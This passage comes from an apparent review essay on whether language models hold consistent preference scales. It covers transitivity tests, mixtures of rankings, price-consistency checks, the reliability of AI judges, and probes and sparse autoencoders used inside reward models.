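This is the study's best evidence for an interval scale, but the test is fairly loose. No model's average error fell much below 0.3, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. A small error can also be weak evidence, because if the two prizes of an even lottery are 0.6 apart, a model that ranks the lottery anywhere between them has an error of at most 0.3.

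*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on completeness, transitivity and two conditions on choices between lotteries. Together, these four conditions guarantee an interval scale. Models met them more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. Mazeika and colleagues accepted only a letter as an answer, so their lottery results may understate how often models would meet the lottery conditions if they reasoned first. However, more reasoning made some AI judges' choices slightly less transitive.

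### Utilities in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside three Llama models. They gave each model one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the mean and spread of the outcome's fitted utility. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the probe predicted choices with accuracy close to chance. Accuracy was higher for the 8-billion-parameter model, and for the 70-billion-parameter model the probe was nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

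The network read each outcome on its own, so its activations contained information about its later choices before it compared any outcomes. However, a general representation of good and bad news would also predict many of the choices, since an outcome like an asteroid impact is bad news in almost any text. The probe also doesn't show that the network uses this information when it chooses.

### A test that assumes no particular curve

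Chawla and colleagues studied seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had 50 items. For each task, the models compared all 1,225 pairs of items repeatedly, with four prompt wordings and in both orders.

Their test relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for any evaluator that has one score per item and the same noise for every item. They order the items by average win rate, take every triple A, B, C in that order, and compute

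shortfall = max{ p(A,B), p(B,C) } − p(A,C)

with negative values set to zero. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. If A beats C 75% of the time, it is zero. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all triples.

Sampling error creates some shortfall even when a single scale exists, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how much to expect. They fitted a curve that predicts one item's win rate against another from the difference between their average win rates. The curve can take any shape as long as it never falls. They then used it to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many comparisons as the real dataset, and checked how often the average shortfall in a simulated dataset was at least as large as the observed one.

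In nearly all combinations of model and task, the observed shortfall was significantly larger than one scale plus random noise would produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Combining choices from several prompts could create such cycles artificially, so the researchers also ran the test separately for each wording and order. All of these tests were significant at the 5% level, and most had the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations can give.

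A statistically significant excess can still be small. The excess over the simulated average ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The smallest values may not mean much, because the test uses differences in average win rate in place of differences in score. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works best when the scores are close together, and its error could account for an excess as small as 0.02 points.

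### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them for each choice. They attribute these rankings to training text from millions of authors with incompatible values, and to later training that combines feedback from many people. They compare the model to an electorate in which each voter has a consistent ranking.

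In their mixture model, the language model uses ranking k with probability w(k), and the probability that it chooses A over B is

p(A,B) = Σ w(k) × [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × σ( s(k,A) − s(k,B) ) ]

Here s(k,A) is A's score in ranking k, σ is the logistic function, and α(k) is the fraction of choices made at random. The fit allows up to five rankings. Chawla and colleagues summarise the fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the model always uses the same ranking and 5 if it uses all five equally often.

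Each cell in the table below shows the median excess shortfall in percentage points, with wording and order held fixed, followed by the effective number of rankings. An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 / 1.6* | 7.8 / 4.9 | 1.7 / 3.0 | 2.1 / 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 3.9 | 1.7 / 2.2 | 1.9 / 2.0 |
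| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 1.9 | 2.4 / 1.0 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 / 3.1 | 3.3 / 1.0 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 3.1 / 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 / 3.5* | 9.2 / 2.4 | 6.3 / 4.9 | 7.7 / 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 / 1.9 | 3.9 / 2.8* | 3.0 / 3.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 / 1.0 | 8.6 / 2.9 | 0.02 / 1.1 | not given / 3.0* |

One ranking is enough, or very nearly enough, to explain the choices in nine of the 28 combinations. For Gemma 4 31B, one is enough on every task except jokes. On the moral dilemmas, the model ranks saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals.

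Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human votes on the moral dilemmas and found three rankings. The most common, with a weight of 59%, resembles Gemma's (correlation 0.68). Another, with a weight of 26%, does the reverse and places doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The rankings in the human data can belong to different people, whereas a language model would have to switch between rankings from one call to the next.

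A mixture of rankings has more parameters than a single ranking, so it will fit the same data more closely. Predicting held-out choices is a fairer test. Chawla and colleagues divided the pairs into five groups and predicted the choices in each group from the other four. In most cases the mixture predicted as well as a single ranking or better, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. It gained little or nothing on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one ranking on those tasks, but they estimate well over one ranking for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations. The extra rankings in those fits may describe the existing data without helping much to predict new choices.

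### Where to put Denver

The clearest example of multiple rankings involves a factual question, the size of US cities. Denver is the 19th largest. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third, almost level with New York, while the model's most common ranking puts it 41st out of 50. Chawla and colleagues report that 13.8% of triples with Denver violate strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples. (An appendix gives the overall rate for this model and task as 42% and doesn't explain the difference.) They call this pattern "structured confusion" because the errors concentrate on particular cities.

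Errors like these can violate strong stochastic transitivity without producing a cycle. Suppose a model ranks Denver third on 41% of calls and 41st on the rest, and always ranks the other cities in the same order. It will choose the fifth city over the fortieth every time, and the fortieth over Denver 59% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires it to choose the fifth city over Denver every time, but it will do so only 59% of the time, a shortfall of 41 points. There is no cycle because the majority choices put Denver below both cities.

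A Thurstone model with one mean per city and a very wide spread for Denver can produce a similar pattern, and Mazeika and colleagues fitted this kind of model in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues' test can therefore reject a single scale with equal noise without rejecting that model. Majority cycles, like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, would be evidence against both. But the table of test results covers shortfalls and departures from Bradley–Terry, and doesn't show whether majority cycles are more common than we'd expect from sampling error. The single-ranking models in the prediction contest also all used the same noise for every item. A Thurstone model with separate spreads would have been a stronger rival to the mixture.

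### Other sources of the violations

Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture of rankings from correlated noise. Suppose that the value a model assigns to puns varies from call to call. This variation cancels when the model compares two puns, so the better one might win 90% of the time even if it is only slightly better. The variation doesn't cancel when either pun is compared with another kind of joke, so the better pun might win 62% of the time and the other 60%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity by 28 points, even though each joke has one average value and the majority choices follow a single ranking.

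The option labels are another possible cause. Chawla and colleagues used random letters instead of "A" and "B" so that a preference for one letter would not always help the same item. According to the paper's pseudocode, however, they drew two letters for each pair and kept them for every wording and both orders. If a model prefers some letters to others, each pair then has its own fixed bias. These biases would cause violations of strong stochastic transitivity under every wording and order, even in a model with a perfect scale. The researchers note that the test could be repeated with fixed labels, but they focused on wording and order.

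Random letters can't explain the gains in prediction, because the letters used for one pair carry no information about another. The gains are therefore better evidence for a mixture than the violations are. The violations are also sometimes large where the mixture has only one ranking, so something other than a change of ranking must cause them there. For example, OLMo 3 7B has an excess shortfall of 7.7 points on half-lives, one of the largest in the study, but an effective number of 1.0.

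The number of rankings is also uncertain. Four of the 28 fits converged poorly. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and the table includes four estimates above four. Each comparison is a separate call, so the researchers never know whether two choices came from the same ranking. They suggest looking for independent evidence of the rankings in the models' written reasoning or activations.

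### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have had a similar disagreement about human choices. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky repeatedly offered people pairs of gambles from a set of five. From each gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by 25 cents. Some people chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, because the odds looked almost the same, but chose the better odds when the gambles were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. Like the car buyer in Shah and colleagues' example, they used a criterion that depended on which pair they were comparing.

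Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged this interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argued that a person may have a consistent ranking at every moment but a different one from time to time, in which case a majority cycle over many trials is not a contradiction. Their test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. Whenever a person's current ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, so any mixture of rankings must satisfy

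p(A,C) ≥ p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1

If choices come from a mixture of rankings, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 40% of the time. A rate of 45% would create a majority cycle that a mixture can still explain, while a rate of 30% would rule out every mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues found that human choices, including those in Tversky's experiment, were largely compatible with this condition.

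Much of the apparent inconsistency in people's choices therefore disappeared once researchers modelled the variation between trials. But they modelled it as a change of ranking, which is much closer to the proposal of Chawla and colleagues than to one fixed scale with noise. Researchers could apply the same inequality directly to language models' choice rates to test for a mixture of rankings, without relying on Bradley–Terry curves or estimating the number of rankings.

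### How both results can hold

When a list of outcomes is very varied, most pairs are easy to choose between. A model may have no clear preference between a kayak and a horse but still choose either over an asteroid impact every time. Suppose that 500 outcomes fall into 50 groups of ten, and that a model always ranks the groups in the same order but chooses within each group as if a coin toss had settled each pair in advance. Only 1.8% of pairs lie within a group, so a single scale could predict about 99% of the choices. Cycles can form only among three outcomes from the same group, and they would occur in about one triple in 14,000. Random samples of pairs and triples would therefore fit a single scale almost perfectly, even though no scale exists within any group.

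Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on random pairs, where this effect is strong. If GPT-4o's error rate of 8% holds for all 124,750 pairs, its utilities mispredict about 10,000 of them. Some of these errors must come from near-ties and imprecise estimates, but the accuracy figure can't show how many come from local disorder. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the misfit was larger than sampling error would produce. With enough comparisons, even a small misfit is detectable, so a scale can summarize a model's choices well even when the test shows it isn't exactly right.

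Small errors matter for some uses of the scale. Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4o's utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, and found that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted each country's utility as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the number of lives, then looked for the numbers of lives that had equal utility. Because of the logarithm, a small shift in utility multiplies the number of lives, most of all where the fitted curve is nearly flat. The first version of the paper also applied the method to the wellbeing of particular individuals, and one exchange rate was 6.4 × 10²¹.

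AI judges usually compare answers to the same prompt, which resemble a group of similar outcomes more than a random draw from 500. High accuracy on kayaks and asteroids is therefore weak evidence that a judge has a scale for comparing two competent essays. Of the tasks that Chawla and colleagues used, choosing the funnier joke is the closest to a judge's work, and all seven models showed excess shortfalls of 1.1 to 5.8 points on it. Larger and newer models may do better. The excess was smaller for Gemma 4 31B than for Gemma 3 12B on all four tasks. But from Qwen 2.5 14B to Qwen 3.6 35B, it fell on jokes and almost vanished on city populations but rose from 3.9 to 8.6 points on moral dilemmas.

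## Do different ways of asking reveal the same scale?

A model's choices can fit one scale while its ratings or prices imply another. If a judge always ranks A over B and B over C, its choices are transitive whether A is worth $5 or $500 more than C. A real interval scale must give the same differences however the question is asked. Checking for this is a stricter test than counting preference cycles, and it goes beyond the lottery tests of Mazeika and colleagues, which used only choices.

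### Two checks on stated prices

Ford and colleagues ran their test of stated prices on six language models. They gave the models short descriptions of a traveller's or tenant's tastes, such as wanting a low fare. In some questions, they asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item. In swap questions, they asked how much to add to the second of two prices to make the person indifferent between the offers. A negative answer meant the second price had to fall.

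Take two offers built from the study's hotel prices and ratings, with invented replies. Offer A is a 2.8-star room at $100 a night, and offer B is a five-star room at $550. The model says that the person would pay at most $180 for the 2.8-star room and $400 for the five-star one. Offer A then leaves the person $80 better off and offer B leaves them $150 worse off, so B would have to cost $230 less to match A. Asked the swap question, however, the model replies that a cut of $150 would be enough. The two methods disagree by $80, about a quarter of the average price, although both still favour A. In general, the price check requires

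swap reply from A to B = (maximum for B − price of B) − (maximum for A − price of A)

The path check uses only swap questions. Let M be the five-star room at $100. Only the price changes between M and B, so the reply for that step should be −$450. If the direct reply from A to B is −$150, the reply from A to M should be +$300, because 300 − 450 = −150. If that reply is +$260 instead, the two steps add up to −$190 and the check fails by $40.

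The study covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms at three prices each, with three descriptions of tastes for each domain. Each model answered the resulting 300 questions 15 times each. Both checks apply to average replies. Repeating a question reduces the random error in its average, but it doesn't remove a lasting disagreement between two kinds of question.

### Amounts that disagree, preferences that mostly hold

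For each domain and description of tastes, Ford and colleagues gave every item the dollar value that best fitted all the replies, then tested whether the remaining error was larger than noise would produce. For every model, they rejected the joint hypothesis that a single set of values fitted the replies in each of the nine cases. Five models failed in all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen probably failed less often because its replies were noisier, which makes disagreement harder to detect. Its average errors on flights and hotels were the largest of the six models.

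The table gives the results of the two checks, with 96 path comparisons and 48 price comparisons per model. A check failed if the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement excluded zero. A preference reversed if the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Path check failed | Preference reversed on path check | Price check failed | Preference reversed on price check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
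| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0.0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The price check failed in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, but the preferred offer clearly reversed in only 2.1% to 12.5%. Changing the question therefore preserved the order of the offers much better than the distances between them. The contrast was clearest for hotels, where the best-fitting values missed the average replies by 19% to 45% of the typical price, compared with 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. Yet only one of the 72 hotel comparisons reversed, compared with 12 of the 108 flight comparisons. Hotel prices ranged from $100 to $1,000, so many of the offers were probably too far apart for even a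 large error to change which one was preferred.

*PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI booking agents, reports a similar split. Changing the prompt format altered how decisively models chose, and with it the dollar values implied by their choices, but not the direction of their preferences.

Small inconsistencies can also add up. In a side test, Ford and colleagues divided a change in an apartment's size or a flight's length into increasing numbers of steps. GPT-OSS 120B's direct reply for the whole change differed from the sum of its replies for the steps by 8.3% of the average price with two steps and 36.2% with 16. For the other five models, the difference at 16 steps was between 10.5% and 17.1%. The test used only four such changes, but it suggests caution about building a long scale from many small comparisons.

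### Could a consistent person fail too?

The price check assumes that utility falls one for one with price, so an extra $100 always reduces the person's satisfaction by the same amount. People with a budget don't behave this way. Someone who can't spend more than $300 a night might give $300 as the maximum for both a good hotel and an excellent one, but strongly prefer the excellent one at equal prices. A model that predicted this person's answers perfectly would fail the check. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question, so they can't tell how much the replies depend on phrasing.

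They had no human baseline either, and people are known to be inconsistent in a similar way. Since 1971, psychologists have found that many people choose a likely, moderate prize over an unlikely, large one but put a higher price on the large one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noise alone could explain much of this. If someone slightly prefers the safer bet and is more careful when choosing than when pricing, they might choose it 90% of the time but give it the higher price only 60% of the time. Even under strong assumptions about noise, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

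O'Donoghue and colleagues then used richer data, with choices and prices from the same people. Assuming normally distributed tastes and noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groupings of the data. Perfect consistency is therefore too high a standard for judging whether models do worse than people. But unequal noise doesn't explain the models' inconsistency in Ford and colleagues' study, because the checks compare average amounts, and errors that average zero would cancel out.

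Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, found a far larger conflict in an older, smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked it to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a stated annual tax. For a household with an income of $75,000, it recommended a yes vote in all 600 trials of the first round, including those with a tax of $3,000. When they asked instead for the most that a household with an income of $100,000 should pay, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy. These answers were 2.8 times as high when the model could reason before naming a figure. The votes may reflect a bias towards "yes", since the researchers did not swap the order of the two options. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did shift towards recommending a no vote as the tax rose, but Alexander and Kling did not ask them for a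 maximum.

In all these experiments, the models made predictions or gave advice about money. Ford and colleagues did not test models that judge answers, where no common unit such as the dollar links a rating to a comparison.

### When scores and comparisons conflict

Even without a shared unit, researchers can check whether the answer with the higher pointwise score wins the direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from the MT-Bench and ArenaHard benchmarks. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 and compared the two answers in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. Scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the small Llama-3.2-3B.

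These rates combine three situations: the lower-scored answer wins, two answers with equal scores produce a winner, or two answers with different scores tie. Only the first directly contradicts the scores. In the second, a judge that valued two answers at 3.6 and 4.4 would round both to 4 but could still pick the better one every time. The published rates don't separate the three situations, so we can't tell from them how often the order reversed.

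The conflict rates are well below the 67% we would expect if scores and comparisons were unrelated and the three outcomes (a win for either side or a tie) were equally common in both. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) uses the same three outcomes to define agreement between ratings and rankings, so its measure of consistency also mixes reversals with cases where only one method gives a tie.

### How much do coarse ratings explain?

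Wang, Song and colleagues blame the conflicts mainly on the five-point scale, on which answers of different quality get the same score. Switching to a 100-point scale removed between 9% and 23% of the conflicts, depending on the judge. This probably understates the effect of coarse ratings, because judges use few of the 100 available scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. Many of the scores that judges do use are also close together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which tested 12 judges on a ten-point scale, the better answers often averaged above 8, and for some judges even the rejected answers averaged between 7 and 8.

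Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could distinguish between answers that it scored equally. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time when it scored them separately, but declared a tie only 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, one answer had a higher reference score in the dataset. GPT-5 almost always chose one answer in direct comparisons of these pairs, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. Direct comparison also achieved 61.2% of the possible gain over picking an answer at random, compared with 21.1% for separate scoring. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised both figures. The advantage of direct comparison was less reliable when the judge had to find the best of four answers.

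Yagubyan takes a less favourable view of comparisons. The study's two judges regularly picked a winner between two good answers, although their average scores for the answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan suggests that a forced choice can make a judge pick a winner when the difference is weak or nonexistent. That can happen, but the small gaps don't show that it did, because Landesberg's judge was usually right about pairs with equal scores. Yagubyan also found no significant difference between the scores of first and second answers across all the questions, but individual pairs could still differ, since the first answer could be better on some questions and worse on others.

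*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that AI judges are better at comparing answers than at scoring them. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers in a public dataset, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with reference scores from GPT-5. When two of its scores differed, though, their order was right 73.6% of the time. The correlation and the 73.6% describe the same pointwise scores, so the contrast between them is less informative than it looks. If ties count as half right, the 73.6% falls to 64.1%, close to the figure of about 63% expected for two normally distributed quantities with a correlation of 0.39. Landesberg's experiment is better evidence for comparisons because it asked the judge a new question.

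### Contradictions caused by ties

Wang, Song and colleagues also found that most contradictions within the comparisons came from ties. Typically, the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C. A judge with a scale could produce this pattern if it needs a minimum difference to name a winner, or if it has a constant position bias. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C but ties A with C is harder to explain, because A and C should differ the most and be the easiest pair to tell apart.

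GPT-4o's judgments contained contradictions in 11.7% of sets of four answers and 24.3% of sets of five. These figures count every set with at least one contradiction, so they are much higher than the share of triples that are inconsistent. A set of four contains four triples, so the 11.7% could arise with only about 3% of triples inconsistent.

### What the remedies achieve

To improve the scores, *TrustJudge* has the judge rate answers out of 100 and averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. If the judge gives 80 a 60% probability and 90 a 40% probability, the answer gets 84, where an ordinary rating would be 80. *TrustJudge* then converts the average back to the original five-point range.

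For comparisons, the method adds the judge's probability for each result (win, loss or tie) across both orders of the two answers and picks the result with the highest total. Like the averaging that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested, this can produce a winner where combining two separate verdicts would give a tie. An alternative keeps the verdict from whichever order is more predictable to the model as text. This also reduced contradictions, but usually by less than adding the probabilities did.

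| Judge | Score conflicts, 5-point scale | Score conflicts, 100-point scale | Score conflicts, weighted 100-point scale | Contradictory sets of four, two verdicts | Contradictory sets of four, summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | not given | 29.2% | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 24.5% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 1.9% |
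| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% |

Some of this improvement is automatic. A tie in the scores counts as a conflict whenever the comparison has a winner, so breaking such ties at random would resolve half of those conflicts. But the new verdicts also matched human-checked comparisons more often, with agreement rising from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. Summing the probabilities therefore recovers some information that two separate verdicts lose.

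The weighted scores helped less with the score conflicts. With them, 15% to 29% of pairs still conflicted, and the rate for a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for mathematical reasoning fell only from 58.8% to 49.3%. Coarse scores therefore can't fully explain the conflicts, unless the judges' probabilities are too concentrated on a few values for averaging to help.

Wang, Song and colleagues also used the scores to select training pairs for direct preference optimization. Weighted scores out of 100 gave slightly better models than scores out of 5. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen model. GPT-4o was the judge, so the gains show that another AI preferred the results but don't establish that the scores measured quality more accurately.

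### Recovering quantities measured another way

An outside measurement makes it easier to test whether separate ratings or comparisons come closer to the truth. Licht and colleagues used three such measurements from political science: fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The reference scores came from Bradley–Terry fits to comparisons by human annotators. Five open-weight models rated each text from 1 to 9 and compared texts in pairs.

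The ratings bunched around a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons ordered the texts better than these raw ratings did, but an average of the possible ratings, weighted by probability, generally did as well as comparisons or better. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted ratings had rank correlations with the reference of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 on the three tasks, against 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for its comparisons.

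Comparisons were mostly more accurate for distances, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, their typical error was 0.16 for fear of immigration and 0.19 for grandstanding, compared with 0.20 and 0.29 for the same model's weighted ratings. Ratings were slightly closer only for the advertisements, at 0.17 against 0.19. This doesn't prove that comparisons measure distance better, because the reference scores also came from comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry curve. But in these results a method could be better at order and worse at distance, so the choice of method depends on what the scores are for.

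People seem to gain more from comparisons than models do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, individual experts' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. Comparing removes the effect of each person's habit of rating high or low. A single AI judge applies the same habits to every text, so there is less for comparisons to correct. The two methods don't match perfectly for people either. In Licht and colleagues' data, experts' direct ratings correlated with the comparison-based scores at 0.85 for the advertisements and 0.77 for fear of immigration.

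*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-weight models on quantities with correct values, including river lengths, building heights and city populations. The researchers asked each model for the individual numbers and, separately, which of two items had the larger one. The order implied by a model's own numbers was consistently more accurate than its direct comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from the procedure, because the researchers kept the most confident of three numerical estimates but averaged the comparisons over 12 prompts.

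The models often seemed to have the right numbers without using them to choose. Their choices also depended on which item came first, which was more famous and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. Larger models relied more on their numbers, especially when the numbers were accurate.

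Landesberg found the reverse, with direct comparison doing better. The results likely differ because a model can recall a river's length from its training text, but no such figure exists for the quality of a new answer. The river example also shows that a model can produce a reasonably accurate number for each item and still not use those numbers to compare the items. When Lehmann and colleagues let the models reason in writing before choosing, models of all sizes followed their own numbers more often.

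## Can a preference score be read from the network's activations?

A model's choices and stated numbers can't show whether it computes a value for each answer, so researchers have looked for one in its activations, usually with a linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a network's activations contain a rating of an answer's quality. We run the network on many answers that people have already rated. For each answer we record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the text. The network's own weights stay fixed. We then look for weights w and a constant b that bring

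predicted rating = w · h + b

as close as possible to the human ratings, where h is the list of activations. If the labels are choices and not ratings, logistic regression predicts the log odds in the same way.

Researchers test the probe by how well it predicts ratings of new answers. Accuracy on the training answers is weak evidence, because a probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labels for 1,000 answers, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, and many also retrain the probe on shuffled labels to check that its accuracy on new answers falls to chance.

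A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. For example, the activations of a judge that always picks the longer answer may still register that one answer contains a false statement, because the network learned to process such statements before it acted as a judge. A probe could then find the more accurate answer even though accuracy has no effect on the verdict. A probe supports only the first of three claims that *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates: that a probe can decode the information, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict.

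In the task-choice experiments of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, a probe on layer 2 predicted the tasks' utilities with a correlation of about 0.6. Activations that early reflect little more than the words of the text, so much of this accuracy probably came from the tasks' topics. Accuracy then rose smoothly and levelled off from the middle layers onward.

### The score direction in a reward model

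A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the final activations, so these weights serve as a probe. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses them to trace the score back through the network.

Each layer of such a network has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total of activations. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the score is therefore an exact sum:

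score = b + w · (starting activations) + Σ w · (output of each block)

Applying w to the running total after each layer shows what the score would be if the network stopped there.

Nadaf measured how the score gap between the better and the worse answer grows through the layers of two 32-layer reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers. The Skywork model has a single output. The other model, ArmoRM, computes 19 scores for different objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network, with little variation between pairs. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average depending on the quality tested, and varied much more.

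Nadaf takes the Skywork result as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output. But the result may show only when the information takes the form that the last layer uses. An earlier layer could hold the same information along a different direction, which these weights wouldn't detect. In the task-choice experiments, probes could predict utility from the early layers, but the direction they used kept changing until about layer 26. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar delay in AI judges. Typically, applying the network's output weights revealed the verdict only at 91% of the network's depth, but replacing activations with those from another run could already change the verdict at 58%. The Skywork model may likewise have determined which answer was better well before the 90% mark.

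Mukherjee and Sitaram also report that a middle layer of a reward model can match human labels better than the model's actual score does. In one comparison, the correlation with human labels was 0.36 for the middle layer and 0.06 for the score. Picking the best of many layers makes such a result more likely, so the true difference may be smaller.

Nadaf measured each block's importance in two ways, and the results conflicted. The first measure was the block's contribution to the sum, which was largest for the last MLPs. The final MLP ranked among the top ten of the 64 blocks in at least 192 of 200 pairs, for both models and for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. For the second measure, Nadaf swapped each block's output for its output on the other answer in the pair and recorded the change in score. On one helpfulness pair, the final MLP contributed 5.6 points to the Skywork model's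 score gap, but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP's output changed the score by 30 points. Across three pairs per model, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, because other blocks can compensate for a late block but nothing can replace an early one. Another, simpler reason for the large early effects is that the first layers encode the words, so swapping their output between two answers partly swaps the text itself. A large effect there doesn't mean that the first layer evaluates anything. The negative correlation may also not hold in general, since it comes from only three pairs per model. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a weak positive correlation (0.32) in the reward models they tested. Both studies still imply that a block's contribution to the sum is a poor guide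 to how much the score depends on that block.

### One number or many?

Several researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find out what goes into a score. This second network rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands, and each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model, and tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean up preference data.

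Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the autoencoder into the reward model. Their largest version takes the activations halfway through a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and discards the later layers. It keeps at most 192 of about 65,000 features for each answer, and the score is their weighted sum:

r = Σ w(i) × z(i)

where z(i) is the strength of feature i. A feature for calculations and programming raises the score, for example, and one for derogatory language lowers it. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of safe answers to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged.

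The labels are approximate. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. The texts for the feature labeled "ethical considerations" include a stock offer to answer further questions, so that feature may partly reward a polite ending.

This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 71.8 scored by a Skywork model that uses all its layers. Half a network can therefore perform competitively. But Zhang, Shi and colleagues retrained the remaining layers to produce the score, so we can't infer that an ordinary reward model has finished computing its score by the halfway point.

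Language models not trained as reward models also contain much of the relevant information. *SparseRM* (2025) reads preferences from a few features of Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary chat model. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most informative features in one layer related to whether a statement was correct, including one for untrue remarks and one for negation or disagreement.

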